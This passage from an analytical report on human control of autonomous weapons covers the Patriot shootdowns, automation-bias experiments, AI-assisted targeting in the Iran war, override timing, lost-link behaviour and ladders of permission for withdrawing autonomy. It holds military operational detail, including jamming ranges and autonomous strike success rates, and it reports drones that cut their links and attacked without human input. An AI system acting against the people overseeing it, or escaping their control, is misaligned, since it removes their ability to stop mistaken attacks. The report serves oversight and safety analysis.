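| The operator doubts | The operator suspects that the attack is wrong | The classifications have been right every night so far |
| The operator decides | The operator orders the munition to stop | Time runs out, or the operator is unsure who may give the order |

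If stopping a wrong attack takes five steps, and each succeeds nine times in ten once the previous one has succeeded, the operator stops the attack about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, uses a standard model that divides an operator's understanding into three levels: perceiving the things in an area, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. An operator who sees a tank, a crowd and a munition on the screen has reached only the first level, but needs to reach the third to stop the attack in time.

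Supervisors struggle to stay attentive because they often have nothing to do. Puscas also describes an "automation conundrum", in which the more reliable a system becomes, the less likely its supervisors are to be ready when it fails. As software improves, it makes fewer errors, but supervisors may catch a smaller share of them.

Supervisors can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Puscas blames a confusing display and too much trust in the ship's Aegis combat system. But according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The two accounts imply opposite remedies, so the case is poor evidence for whether crews should trust their systems more or less.

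### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, a US air and missile defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three people. It has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery began tracking it. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. The radar display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew sent a "friend or foe" signal and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. (Puscas gives ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, but the inquiry's figure is the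 better one for the Tornado.)

Other information could have saved the aircraft, but none of it reached the crew:

- The Tornado's "friend or foe" equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, which the cockpit did not show.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.
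- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required.

The crew were paying attention and checked the track, but they had little reason to doubt the symbol. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused their training on spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. According to the American Forces Press Service (2004), US investigators found no negligence, and nobody faced discipline.

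After this accident, commanders tried to give themselves a chance to check targets again before firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist with long experience of the system, explains that units left the Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

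The director either did not know what the order would do in that mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight, which Hawley considered unwarranted and a case of hindsight bias. The standby setting was a sensible precaution, but it created a combination of modes in which an order to prepare would make the system fire.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the 2003 Iraq war. US Patriot units made 11 engagements, nine against enemy missiles and two (18%) that hit friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so there was only about one fatal error per 20,000 sorties. A crew could watch friendly aircraft for weeks without seeing the computer make a mistake and conclude that it was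 almost never wrong, even though it was wrong nearly one time in five when it indicated a missile to shoot at.

The Army had some warning. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of operational tests had already revealed misclassified tracks, but that this knowledge was not included in operator training. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This prevented further accidents but also removed much of the Patriot's value, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission.

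### What experiments have found

Accidents show how supervision can fail, but not how often it does. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify pictured aircraft as their own side's or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they each completed ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

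Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this to mean that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who can barely do the task has good reason to follow advice from a tested system. The experiment therefore measures willingness to defer to AI better than it measures automation bias, the tendency to defer too much.

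Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, and looked at the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves.

| Measure | West Point cadets | General public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
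| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all AI rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice, share of all AI rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted estimate controls for practice scores, AI background, age and sex, so the cadets' greater skill at the task doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still being tested, while the public made almost no distinction. That is encouraging, although the cadets' figure for following wrong advice comes from only 20 cases. Horowitz and Kahn had seen no reason to expect the public and military personnel to differ on this task, and the later result counts against that assumption.

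The bottom row of the table is less informative than it looks, because it seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about 44% of them, which makes about 519 rounds with advice, and the researchers counted 516. A cadet who had already given the right answer had nothing to change, so counting this as rejection would greatly exaggerate distrust of AI.

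Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The participants were volunteer cadets from one academy who earned a little course credit, and most had never commanded anyone in combat. None of them faced fear, exhaustion, pressure from a superior to answer quickly, or the knowledge that a wrong answer would kill someone.

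A more basic difference is that the survey asked for an answer to every picture, whereas the supervisor of an autonomous weapon may have to act, after hours of doing nothing, to stop something that will otherwise happen. Psychologists call it an error of omission when a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The cadet experiment could not measure such errors, which are probably the more important kind for a weapon in its autonomy mode.

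### Approving targets in the Iran war

The US war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows how approval can fail even when a person makes every decision. US forces used the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps staff identify targets. It is a decision-support tool rather than an autonomous weapon because it gives information to commanders, who decide whether to strike.

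*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a *Newsweek* analysis (O'Connor, 2026), reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 within a month. The first day averaged one target every 86 seconds, but people could have had longer than that to check each target, because many teams work at once and planners can prepare targets before a war.

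The number of staff matters more than the average rate. Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each takes 167 hours, which 21 officers could do in one eight-hour shift. Spending four hours checking each target against fresh images and other sources would take 500 analysts the same shift. A force under pressure can easily provide the first kind of review and call it human approval. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier finding that one Army corps, using Maven, needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Some of those 2,000 people may have been the ones who would have noticed a mistake.

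On the first day of the war, a strike hit a school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission put the death toll at 157, and Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that the site had changed but nobody had adequately updated the intelligence record. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not yet published its inquiry, so the AI's exact role remained unsettled.

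If these reports are right, an officer could have read everything on the screen carefully and still approved the strike, because it all came from the outdated record. Planners without AI made a similar mistake with the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to check a different source.

US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). A second AI check could catch an outdated record if it compares the record with new images, but if it draws on the same database, it will repeat the error and give the officer another reason not to check. The question affects a large organisation. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that a Pentagon official put the number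 of Maven users at more than 100,000.

Better-trained officers would not solve the problem if their superiors set the wrong standard. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli system for recommending targets in Gaza, had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the system's use instead reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. An operator who correctly applies such a standard may approve many wrong targets without any automation bias.

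### Displays and explanations

A better display could have helped both Patriot crews. The first crew's display showed only a missile symbol. It might also have shown which criteria the track met, that a silent aircraft could have a broken transponder, and that the track was heading towards a friendly air base. The second unit's display could have warned that making a launcher ready would fire it immediately. These changes are cheap compared with a new radar, although nobody can now test whether they would have prevented either accident.

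Puscas warns that a clear display is not the same as a simple one, which may just hide complexity from the operator. Designers can also try to keep operators mentally involved by having them search for particular objects or investigate anomalies. Puscas cites British military guidance that this improves engagement, but an expert interviewed for the report stressed that the tasks must be meaningful. A supervisor who is asked to confirm every ten minutes that they are awake may just press the button out of habit.

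The value of explanations from the AI is less certain. One common technique, LIME, changes parts of an image and uses the resulting changes in the model's score to estimate which parts mattered most. A display that highlights those parts could expose an obvious mistake, such as a model responding to snow, but a highlighted turret could equally belong to a burnt-out tank. Puscas notes that LIME is sometimes unreliable, and that explanations of past behaviour are less useful during an operation than a live view of what the system is doing. Dashboards also give the operator more to understand, which can weaken control.

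Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found that the most effective designs encourage people to verify an answer independently, and that some explanations increase misplaced trust. For the supply route, a second camera angle would therefore probably help a supervisor more than a paragraph explaining why the software identified a tank.

### Training with deliberate errors

Before 2003, Patriot training rewarded crews for completing drills correctly. The Defense Science Board, quoted in Hawley's 2007 report, recommended exercises that were confusing and included "unbriefed surprises". This makes sense because people who have only ever seen the computer give right answers have had no practice in doubting it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

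After the shootdowns, Army instructors added similar incidents to training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short, that soldiers moved to other jobs before becoming proficient, and that the same kinds of mistakes still occurred when tests departed from the script. This record supports including deliberate errors in training, but suggests that adding a few scenarios is not enough.

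Planted errors would also let a commander measure how well supervision works. If an operator catches all 30 of 30 planted errors, the 3/*n* rule described earlier gives an upper bound of about 10% on the share the operator would miss. The bound holds only for similar conditions, so instructors should plant the errors during long, quiet shifts. An operator who expects an error every five minutes will look much more alert than one who has seen none for hours.

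### Fewer weapons per operator

Giving each operator fewer weapons should reduce overload, but the experiments described here did not test this. To see why the number matters, suppose each munition sends six alerts an hour at random times, and the operator needs 30 seconds to check each one. If the operator is busy for a share *u* of the time, the average wait before the operator can start on a new alert is 30 × *u* / (2 × (1 − *u*)) seconds, by a standard formula.

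| Munitions per operator | Time spent on alerts | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 1 second |
| 5 | 25% | 5 seconds |
| 10 | 50% | 15 seconds |
| 18 | 90% | 2 minutes 15 seconds |

Increasing the number of munitions per operator from 10 to 18 makes alerts wait nine times as long for the operator's attention. If a munition attacks one minute after sending an alert, an operator supervising 18 will often be too late, even with no radio delay. Real alerts also tend to arrive together, for example when a convoy appears, so commanders should plan for the busiest ten minutes of the night rather than the average.

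At the other end of the table, an operator with one munition has nothing to check 95% of the time. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's investigation of the Patriot accidents, called this "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Giving an operator fewer weapons will not solve the problem. Shorter shifts and useful work between alerts might help, but Hawley concluded that it is unrealistic to expect people to stay highly vigilant over automated systems for long periods.

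## Taking back control during an attack

An operator who has noticed the refugees beside the tank still has to stop the munition before it hits. An override is a human action that stops or changes what a weapon is doing during a mission. The operator might abort the attack, redirect the munition to another target or place, steer it by hand, or destroy it in the air.

### What each override needs

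| Override | Communication link | Weapon | Operator | Too late when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abort | One short message | A safe alternative to attacking, such as climbing away with the warhead disarmed | Has to know only that this attack is wrong | The munition is too close to turn away |
| Redirect | A message with the new target, and a picture good enough to choose it | Enough fuel, height and room to turn | Has to find a lawful target and have authority to choose it | The munition can't reach anything else |
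| Steer by hand | Continuous video and control signals with little delay | Controls that accept manual input during the final approach | Needs piloting skill and full attention for one munition | The delay exceeds the time left to correct the course |
| Destroy | One short message, or none if the weapon triggers it automatically | A self-destruct charge | Has to know who is underneath | The explosion would hurt the people the operator wants to protect |

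Steering by hand is the most demanding way to take back control. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a US think tank's study based on dozens of interviews, reports signal delays of two to three seconds on Ukrainian drones. A munition flying at 50 metres per second covers 100 to 150 metres in that time. Small, cheap piloted drones usually succeed in only 10 to 15% of missions, and even highly skilled pilots typically reach only 30 to 50%. A supervisor who has to take the controls without warning will probably do worse.

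Some designs leave the operator little control once an attack has begun. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting module, flies the drone to the target after the pilot locks on. While the link works, the pilot can still make small corrections, for example to hit a tank where its armour is thinner. These corrections would not save people standing next to the tank, so a commander should ask whether the weapon also has an abort command.

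Redirecting a weapon can make an attack worse. In RBC-Ukraine's *Russian drones guided live to hit cars and troops* (2026), a Ukrainian air force spokesman described operators deliberately guiding Shahed attack drones towards cars and mobile air-defence teams. The same link would have let them steer the drones away from cars. Redirecting should therefore require more authority than aborting, because a mistaken abort usually wastes one munition, while a mistaken redirection can kill the wrong people.

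### The French committee's list

The Defence Ethics Committee's five suggested means of taking control all have costs, and some of them conflict.

Constant communication makes every other override possible, but an enemy can jam radio signals or use them to locate the operator. A fibre-optic cable avoids both problems. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses now trail such a cable, up from about 20%. The cable's length limits the drones' range, though, and the cable can snag or break.

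With location tracking, the operator knows which munition to stop and what lies beneath it. After the mission, clearance teams can also use it to find a munition that came down without exploding. The Defence Ethics Committee points out that armed forces are still searching for old sea mines and digging up shells whose positions nobody tracked.

The committee considers a device that can disable the weapon very important. The device should not depend on the recognition software, since a fault in that software may be the reason for the abort.

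Confirming an order by two different means protects against mistakes and against an enemy who has broken into the network. This works well for redirecting a munition, but when aborting an attack, waiting for a second confirmation could use up the remaining time. A digital signature would be a better safeguard for an abort order, because the munition's computer can check it almost instantly.

Self-destruction after a lost link is for cases where no order can get through. The committee says that designers must adapt it to the weapon's speed and surroundings, which makes sense because an explosion that is harmless over open sea could kill people in a town. Brief interruptions should not trigger it. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and a munition flying at 50 metres per second would cross a zone with a 300-metre radius in 12 seconds. The self-destruct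 timer would have to run for longer than that, and the munition should not attack in the meantime.

The committee also warns against treating people as a last resort who take over whenever the automated functions "don't know what to do". People responsible for a decision must be able to control it, and those who are used to automation may refuse to take over or lose confidence in their ability to cope. If a munition first refers an uncertain case to the operator 200 metres from the target, the operator has four seconds to respond. Referring uncertain cases to a human works only if the munition does it early and breaks off the attack when the operator doesn't answer.

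### The time condition

An override works only if

reporting delay + human decision + return delay + weapon response < time to impact.

Suppose a munition is 1,500 metres from its target and flying at 50 metres per second, so it will hit in 30 seconds. The operator needs 8 seconds to judge an attack. The report takes 2 seconds to arrive, the order takes 1 second to get back and the munition takes 2 seconds to turn away, which adds 5 seconds. If several munitions begin attacks at the same moment, the operator has to judge them one after another.

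| Attack | Operator has decided after | Munition has turned away after | Time to spare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 10 seconds | 13 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Second | 18 seconds | 21 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Third | 26 seconds | 29 seconds | 1 second |
| Fourth | 34 seconds | 37 seconds | None: it hit 7 seconds earlier |

One operator can therefore handle three simultaneous attacks but not four, and the third only just. If a poor connection adds two seconds, the order to stop the third comes too late. It also comes too late if a jammer blocks the signal over the last 300 metres to the target, because the order then has to arrive within 24 seconds and the third arrives after 27.

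The time available to take back control depends partly on the range at which the weapon recognises its target. CSIS puts this range at about one kilometre on average in combat and up to two kilometres in the best conditions. At the same speed, one kilometre leaves 20 seconds, enough for one decision, and two kilometres leaves enough for four. A commander could also gain time by requiring slower approaches, although these would give the enemy longer to shoot the munition down.

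Two seconds may not be enough time for the munition to turn away. If it accelerates sideways at 20 metres per second squared, it moves 40 metres in that time (½ × 20 × 2²). Whether 40 metres is enough to spare the refugees depends on the warhead and on whether it is disarmed.

### Swarms and incoming missiles

If fifty drones attacked at once under these assumptions, a commander would need 17 operators to judge every attack. One operator could manage if the drones attacked one at a time, eight seconds apart, but the whole attack would then take nearly seven minutes and a convoy would scatter.

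A group abort is much faster. A single order could stop all fifty drones within 13 seconds if it reached every one of them, but it would also stop the valid attacks. The commander could prepare a narrower order, such as one that cancels every attack within 300 metres of a point the operator marks on the map. This would protect the refugees and let attacks elsewhere continue.

Manufacturers promote autonomy partly because it reduces the need for operators. In 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a representative of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics says that autonomous functions let one operator control more drones at once. This is true of flying the drones, but judging an attack takes the operator as long as before. CSIS described Ukrainian swarming in early 2025 as small-scale experiments, so there was little combat experience of supervising swarms then.

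In missile defence, the speed of the incoming missile determines how long a ship's crew has to decide. Under the same assumptions, if a missile takes 15 seconds to cover the last five kilometres, the crew has time for one decision, but not enough to deal with two missiles arriving together. A missile travelling at five times the speed of sound covers that distance in about three seconds. The crew then has to decide beforehand when the system may fire automatically and in which direction, and keep a way of stopping it altogether.

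Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), by the retired general Eric Wesley and the technology executive Aaron Poynton, notes that a House bill on autonomous weapons exempts missile defences. They infer that commanders may also be able to exercise their judgment in advance in other missions, because an exhausted operator's last-second click can become a formality. But the exemption is weak support for removing the decision on each attack in those missions, since a ship under attack cannot delay the incoming missile, while a munition over a road can usually circle until someone has looked again. Wesley and Poynton still want commanders to be able to end an operation.

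### When the link fails

Before launch, the commander has to choose what the weapon will do if it loses contact.

| Behaviour | Control that remains | Military cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return | Nothing happens until someone launches the weapon again | A cheap jammer can turn back a whole attack, and the return flight may reveal the launch site |
| Wait | The operator can resume control if the link recovers | The weapon uses up fuel and is easier to shoot down, while the target may leave |
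| Continue on its route without attacking | The link may recover beyond the jamming | Targets inside the jammed area escape, and a straight course is easy to predict |
| Attack within its limits | Only the limits set before launch | The attack goes ahead, but nobody can stop a mistake that harms friendly troops or civilians |

The VGI-9 module, used on Ukrainian drones, has a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction so that the drone can fly through a jammed area. Ukrainian drones now also commonly finish an attack on their own once the operator has confirmed the target. According to CSIS, this kind of autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The figures come from interviews rather than a controlled comparison, but a difference this large explains why armed forces want the technology. Trench Art reports that the technology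 spread to short-range explosive drones on a large scale in 2025 and to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

A drone can lose contact with its operator even without enemy jamming. The Hornet strike drone communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and 24 Канал reports that it can lose the signal during sharp manoeuvres or a steep dive. Its automatic tracking then completes the attack. CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* describes a strike on a Russian vehicle in which the link was poor but the drone stayed locked on the target.

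In such attacks a person has chosen the target, but may not be able to change the decision. A drone that locks on at one kilometre and flies at 50 metres per second takes 20 seconds to arrive. In that time someone on foot can walk about 28 metres, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour can cover almost 280. The operator therefore has to consider both who is at the target now and who could reach it before the drone does.

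Letting a weapon choose a new target after losing contact is much riskier. Some weapons may have no control link at all. *Russia's Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered* (Litnarovych, 2026) reports that investigators found a Russian Molniya strike drone with a camera and a computer but no control antenna. If it never had one, none of the four overrides was available after launch. Three days after that report, a Russian drone with an autonomous targeting system exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, according to *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026).

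A Russian drone attack on Kyiv killed nine people on 2 December 2026. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the Ukrainian president, as saying that Ukraine was blocking both satellite navigation and radio control of the Shahed drones. He said they were therefore selecting targets with their onboard systems and hitting the city practically at random. He inferred this partly from the pattern of strikes, so some details may turn out to be wrong. If he is right, jamming can keep a piloted drone from hitting a particular target but leave it able to hit something else. A commander who programs a weapon to keep attacking without a link to its operator has to expect this, because jamming over a defended city is predictable.

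Some forces cut the link on purpose. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that, in a test near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers with no further human input. Ukraine has not confirmed this. Such a mission may leave no video or operator logs, so the commander might never learn that an override had been necessary.

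For the supply route, a reasonable setting would be to fly on for up to half a minute without attacking and then return. The commander could allow a munition to finish an attack the operator had already approved, but only on stretches of road closed to civilians.

### Building in ways back

*Reentering the Loop*, a Lieber Institute post by law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp, assumes that states will one day field fully autonomous weapons after confirming that the weapons can comply with the law. Jensen and Sharp argue that states should still build in ways for people to re-enter the decision, because the software will be unable to interpret some situations.

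One example of a person overruling a computer is a Soviet officer who declined to report an apparent missile attack, even though the computer rated its data as highly reliable. There were no missiles. The case is good evidence that human judgment can catch a computer's error, but weaker evidence that overrides work in combat, because the officer was assessing a warning, not trying to stop a weapon seconds from impact.

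Jensen and Sharp expect people to become more reluctant to intervene as the machines improve, and they want states to encourage intervention when circumstances call for it. They also acknowledge that intervening can make the result worse, or even unlawful. How often intervening makes the result worse depends on how many of the machine's attacks are wrong. If 20 of 1,000 attacks are wrong, an operator who stops 70% of the wrong attacks and 5% of the right ones prevents 14 wrong attacks but also stops 49 right ones.

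Letting the operator stop attacks is probably worthwhile on the supply route, because the force can often attack a tank later. On a warship, the same operator might prevent 14 mistaken shots but let 49 real missiles through. Stopping attacks also becomes less useful as the software improves. If only 2 attacks in 1,000 were wrong, the operator would prevent one or two of them and still stop about 50 correct ones. Commanders should therefore make it easy to abort attacks that can wait, and train crews more carefully before letting them stop a defensive shot.

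Jensen and Sharp would hold people responsible for an unjustified intervention that causes harm, but not for one that was reasonable in the circumstances, whatever its result. The standard is fair, but it could discourage operators from intervening if their superiors investigate only interventions, because doing nothing would always be safer for the operator. Commanders should also review attacks that an operator had time to stop and didn't.

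### A five-second minimum

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group behind *Hands on the Trigger*, proposed that Congress require autonomous weapons to give a human at least five seconds to decide before using lethal force. Operational commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, if they notified Congress. The proposal would make human approval the norm and full autonomy an exception requiring justification.

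The proposal exempts defences that must act without delay. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* cites Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles from anti-tank weapons within milliseconds, and guns that intercept rockets and mortar rounds. By default, the rule would cover attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft when time is not critical.

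The figure of five seconds comes mainly from studies of drivers taking over from automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers could not form even a minimal understanding of the situation, and their understanding kept improving until about seven seconds. The group says it used driving studies because there is little research on weapons. These studies probably underestimate the time a munition's operator needs, because the operator has to interpret a remote image and consider who might be hidden from view, while a driver looks directly at the road ahead.

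The group also cites research in which ten-second delays in position updates made it harder for soldiers to tell friend from foe. That research concerns outdated information, so it is little help in deciding how long an operator should have to think.

The Patriot accidents support the proposed minimum less strongly than the group suggests. The group says the operator had less than ten seconds in the Tornado case, but by the RAF inquiry's figure the crew had far more time than the minimum and still fired. The exemption might have applied anyway, because the computer had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile.

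In the worked example, the operator needs eight seconds for each decision, so a five-second window would be too short for even one. If three munitions began attacks together, their windows would coincide, leaving the operator less than two seconds for each. A useful law would have to guarantee time for each target, starting when the operator receives a usable picture.

The rule would be a small disadvantage on missions like the one over the supply route, where a munition can circle for another five seconds. It would be a greater disadvantage against an enemy whose weapons have no such delay, as the group concedes. Jamming is a harder problem, because a delay achieves nothing when no one can receive the picture or send an order. Commanders would also have the strongest reason to use the waiver when their communications are jammed. Congress could reduce that risk by allowing a waiver for lost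 communications only where the commander has good grounds to believe no civilians are in the area.

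## Withdrawing and restoring the autonomy mode

Aborting the attack saves the refugees beside the tank, but the munition then goes back to circling over the supply route and may attack the next vehicle that matches its target profile. That is acceptable if the refugees happened to be passing, but not if the operator aborted because the software had mistaken an ambulance for a tank, since every munition with that software may make the same mistake. The commander then needs to stop the munitions from attacking without fresh human input, while leaving them in the air. Unlike an override, which stops a single action, this withdrawal of autonomy lasts until someone restores it.

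A withdrawal order also has to cover attacks that have already begun. If the reason is a recognition fault, the order should abort them. If the commander is withdrawing autonomy because refugees will reach the road in an hour, an attack on a lone tank can continue.

### A ladder of permissions

In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli distinguishes legal authority, which only people have, from a weapon's "permission state", the set of actions its software may carry out without fresh human input. He proposes separate evidence requirements for each kind of action. The table applies this idea to the supply route, with the most dangerous permission at the top.

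| Permission | What the munition may do | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | Strike a vehicle without asking | Everything below, plus a current permission from command |
| Propose a target | Send a picture to the operator and wait for a decision | A consistent identification and a working link |
| Track | Follow one vehicle | An unbroken view of it |
| Observe | Record traffic | A working camera |
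| Navigate | Circle, move or return | A reliable position, or a backup way of navigating |

If the commander removes only the top permission, the munition still looks for targets but attacks only those an operator approves. If the commander removes the top two, it works as a surveillance drone, though it still carries a warhead.

Faults do not always affect the permissions in this order. Smoke over the road can rule out everything except navigation. If satellite navigation fails, the munition can still watch the road, but its software can't confirm that a target is inside the permitted area, so the munition should lose permission to attack. If the link breaks, the munition can't propose a target but could still physically attack. Wherever civilians may be near, the commander should therefore make permission to attack depend on a working link.

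Commanders already set different levels of permission to fire for human crews. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command*, an opinion essay, describes the three "weapons control statuses" of the US armed forces. Under "weapons hold", a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets it has positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. The essay proposes using the same statuses for autonomous weapons. It would require "weapons hold" in a crowded city, with a human authorising each engagement. A commander could then withdraw a weapon's autonomy mode by changing its status from "free" to "hold", an order that air defence crews already understand. But for a machine, "positively identified" means a score above some threshold, so the commander would also have to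 know the threshold.

Permissions can also differ by type of threat. According to the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, commanders of Aegis warships choose among preset doctrines that set different levels of autonomy for different threats. A captain could presumably choose one that stops automatic fire at aircraft but keeps it against missiles.

### What can trigger a withdrawal

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
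| --- | --- | --- |
| Commander's order | Refugees are heading for the road | It needs a working link |
| Expiry time | Nobody has renewed the permission for an hour | It may take effect in the middle of a battle |
| Failed self-check | The ordinary and heat-sensing cameras give conflicting results | It misses faults that no one designed a check for |
| Breach of mission limits | The munition drifts away from the permitted stretch of road | A false satellite signal can hide the breach |
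| Incident elsewhere in the fleet | Another munition with the same software hits an ambulance | Someone has to notice the incident and report it |

Oktenli describes a recent essay in *Military Review*, a US Army journal, that supports the commander's own power to withdraw autonomy. It argues that commanders should build their standards for selecting targets into an autonomous weapon's engagement logic, supervise its performance continuously, and withdraw the authority they have delegated if reliability degrades or conditions change.

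To apply that advice, a commander needs a way to tell when reliability has fallen. Suppose tests in similar traffic suggest that 3% of the vehicles a munition flags will not be real targets, and an analyst reviews the video of the last 30 it flagged. If the software is working as tested, the chance of finding four or more mistakes is about 1%. If the true share of mistakes has risen to 20%, the chance is about 88%. Withdrawing autonomy after four mistakes in 30 would usually catch a decline this serious and rarely cause a false alarm. The analyst should review flagged vehicles before the munitions attack them, so that mistakes can be found before vehicles that aren't targets are hit.

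The weapon's own confidence scores cannot replace this review. ARI warns that a model trained in one environment may give confident but wrong answers in another. For example, a munition that mistakes every combine harvester for a target with a confidence of 0.97 would pass a check that flags only low scores.

A munition whose link has failed may never receive news of an incident elsewhere, so an expiry time on its permission to attack is an important backstop. If permission lasts an hour and an operator renews it every ten minutes, an unreachable munition can go on attacking for at most an hour after the last renewal. If permission covers a whole six-hour mission, the munition might repeat a known mistake until the mission ends. The munition needs an internal clock to enforce the expiry time, because an enemy who sends false satellite navigation signals may also be able to falsify the time.

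Software that has gone wrong should not control its own permissions. In a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli proposes a mechanism outside the AI model that decides whether each action is authorised, preferably with some hardware that the AI system cannot control. An enemy who deceives the model would still have to defeat this mechanism. The separation is less useful if both rely on the same sensors, because a false position reading could mislead both.

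The Department of Defense's safety guide for unmanned systems distinguishes a "command entity", always a human, from a "control entity", which may be a human or software. Both can authorise another control entity, withdraw that authorisation or transfer it. For weapons, it would be safer to let software and any operator withdraw permission to attack, since correcting a mistaken withdrawal can usually wait, but to let only the commander or an officer the commander has named restore it.

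### Emergency deactivation in the French guidelines

French guideline G17 calls for mechanisms that keep a PALWS under human control, "including emergency deactivation systems if necessary". The Defence Ethics Committee regards a disabling device as "merely one solution" among many technical and organisational safeguards, and wants the choice of the device and its operating procedures to be well justified.

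That caution makes sense because switching a weapon off can be dangerous. A munition switched off over a town will fall on it. If only the recognition software is faulty, withdrawing the autonomy mode leaves the munition flying and lets an operator send it somewhere safe. Full deactivation is better when the flight controls have failed or an enemy has taken over the weapon.

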